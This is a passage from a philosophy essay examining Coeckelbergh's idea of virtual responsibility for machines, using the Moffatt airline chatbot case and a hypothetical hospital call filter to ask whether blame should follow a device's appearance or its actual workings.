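Moffatt's case also shows that a customer can easily be wrong about whose surrogate a program is. The chatbot answered Moffatt's questions much as a travel agent might, but it was the airline's surrogate.

### Judging by appearance

Coeckelbergh would set aside much of this discussion of what the assistant is really like. He thinks nobody can apply the standard account of moral agency, because it requires us to know whether others have free will and consciousness, and we can't establish this even about our neighbours. Yet we easily praise and blame our neighbours, because we go by how they appear to us and what dealing with them is like. Someone who seriously wondered every morning whether his wife was a robot would seem mad. Coeckelbergh compares social life to the theatre, where a good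 actor really appears to have his character's feelings and nobody in the audience asks whether he has them.

He proposes that we treat machines in the same way. If a robot appeared to choose freely, apply moral principles and imagine how its acts would affect others, we should hold it responsible to the extent that it appeared to do these things, whatever was happening inside. He calls this virtual responsibility. Only virtual blame and punishment should follow, so it would be enough for the robot to look unhappy when we scolded it.

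In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought that robots failed this test, and that people should therefore blame users and designers when something went wrong, unless they could show that they were not responsible. A phone assistant can now apologise at length, explain what it should have checked, and describe a missed call from the point of view of the father waiting in hospital. Anyone who applies Coeckelbergh's test today has to seriously consider whether the assistant passes, at least during a conversation.

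Suppose the company that makes the learning phone sells its call filter in two versions with the same filtering code. Both block the call from the hospital. One displays "1 call blocked". The other also says, in a quiet voice, that it is sorry and should have let the call through. On Coeckelbergh's view, the second is the better candidate for virtual blame. But the same rule blocked the call in both versions, and an engineer would fix that rule in either case.

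Coeckelbergh could accept this, because he is asking how people should live with machines, not how to repair them. The example is still awkward for him. He observes that designers can give a machine whatever mask they want. If the amount of blame a machine attracts depends on its mask, a manufacturer can arrange for its product to take the blame. The safeguard is that this blame is only virtual, so the designers could still bear real responsibility. An apology from the chatbot would not have replaced the $650.88 that Moffatt needed.

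Coeckelbergh also claims that courts can never get beyond appearances. No judge can look inside a defendant's mind, but a court can discover that an appearance was misleading. Suppose a driver says that her brakes failed, and she seems honest, but a mechanic then finds that the brakes work perfectly. The court now knows more about what happened, not just about how the driver comes across. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and it is hard to see what could make one more adequate except being closer to what the person really did and thought.

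Investigators can often go further with a phone, for instance by running the same call through the filter again. Coeckelbergh might answer, correctly, that none of this would tell them whether the phone was conscious, but they can find out why the hospital's call didn't ring without knowing that.

Coeckelbergh also has doubts about punishing machines. A virtual punishment might satisfy someone's wish for revenge without hurting anybody, but he doesn't think it would make people safer, and he suspects it would make society less humane.

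### What people's reactions can show

Someone might take Coeckelbergh's idea further and say that treating a thing as a moral agent makes it one. A banknote is money because people accept it, and no one could discover this by examining the note. If moral agency worked the same way, a phone would become a moral agent once enough people blamed it. Timaite and Castelle's view of agency as a social status has something in common with this idea.

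A banknote needs only general acceptance to work as money. But even if everyone blamed the basic phone, it still couldn't understand the complaint or do better because of it. An assistant might do better after a complaint, but people would then disagree about whether it had understood, and more complaints would not settle the disagreement.

Reactions are also hard to interpret. "It's the phone's fault" can mean that the phone deserves blame, or only that the problem is in the phone and not the network. People say it's the battery's fault when a torch goes out, but they don't resent the battery. A researcher asking phone owners about fault would need to separate these meanings, or she would count both as blame. She would also need to vary one feature at a time. If owners blamed the filter that apologised but not the silent one, they would be responding to the voice. If they blamed a learning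 filter more than a fixed one with the same voice, they might be responding to something closer to what Floridi has in mind.

For some purposes, people's reactions are what matter. Rivers had to decide whether it was reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot, which depends partly on how customers ordinarily treat a company's answers. If a designer finds that people trust an apologetic assistant more than its record justifies, that is a good reason to make it less apologetic.

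Legal practice is no better as a guide to what a device is. People can sue a company even though it feels no shame, partly because it owns things and can pay. A parliament could make every phone a legal person with a small insurance fund, so that customers could claim against the phone, but this wouldn't give the phone any grasp of right and wrong.
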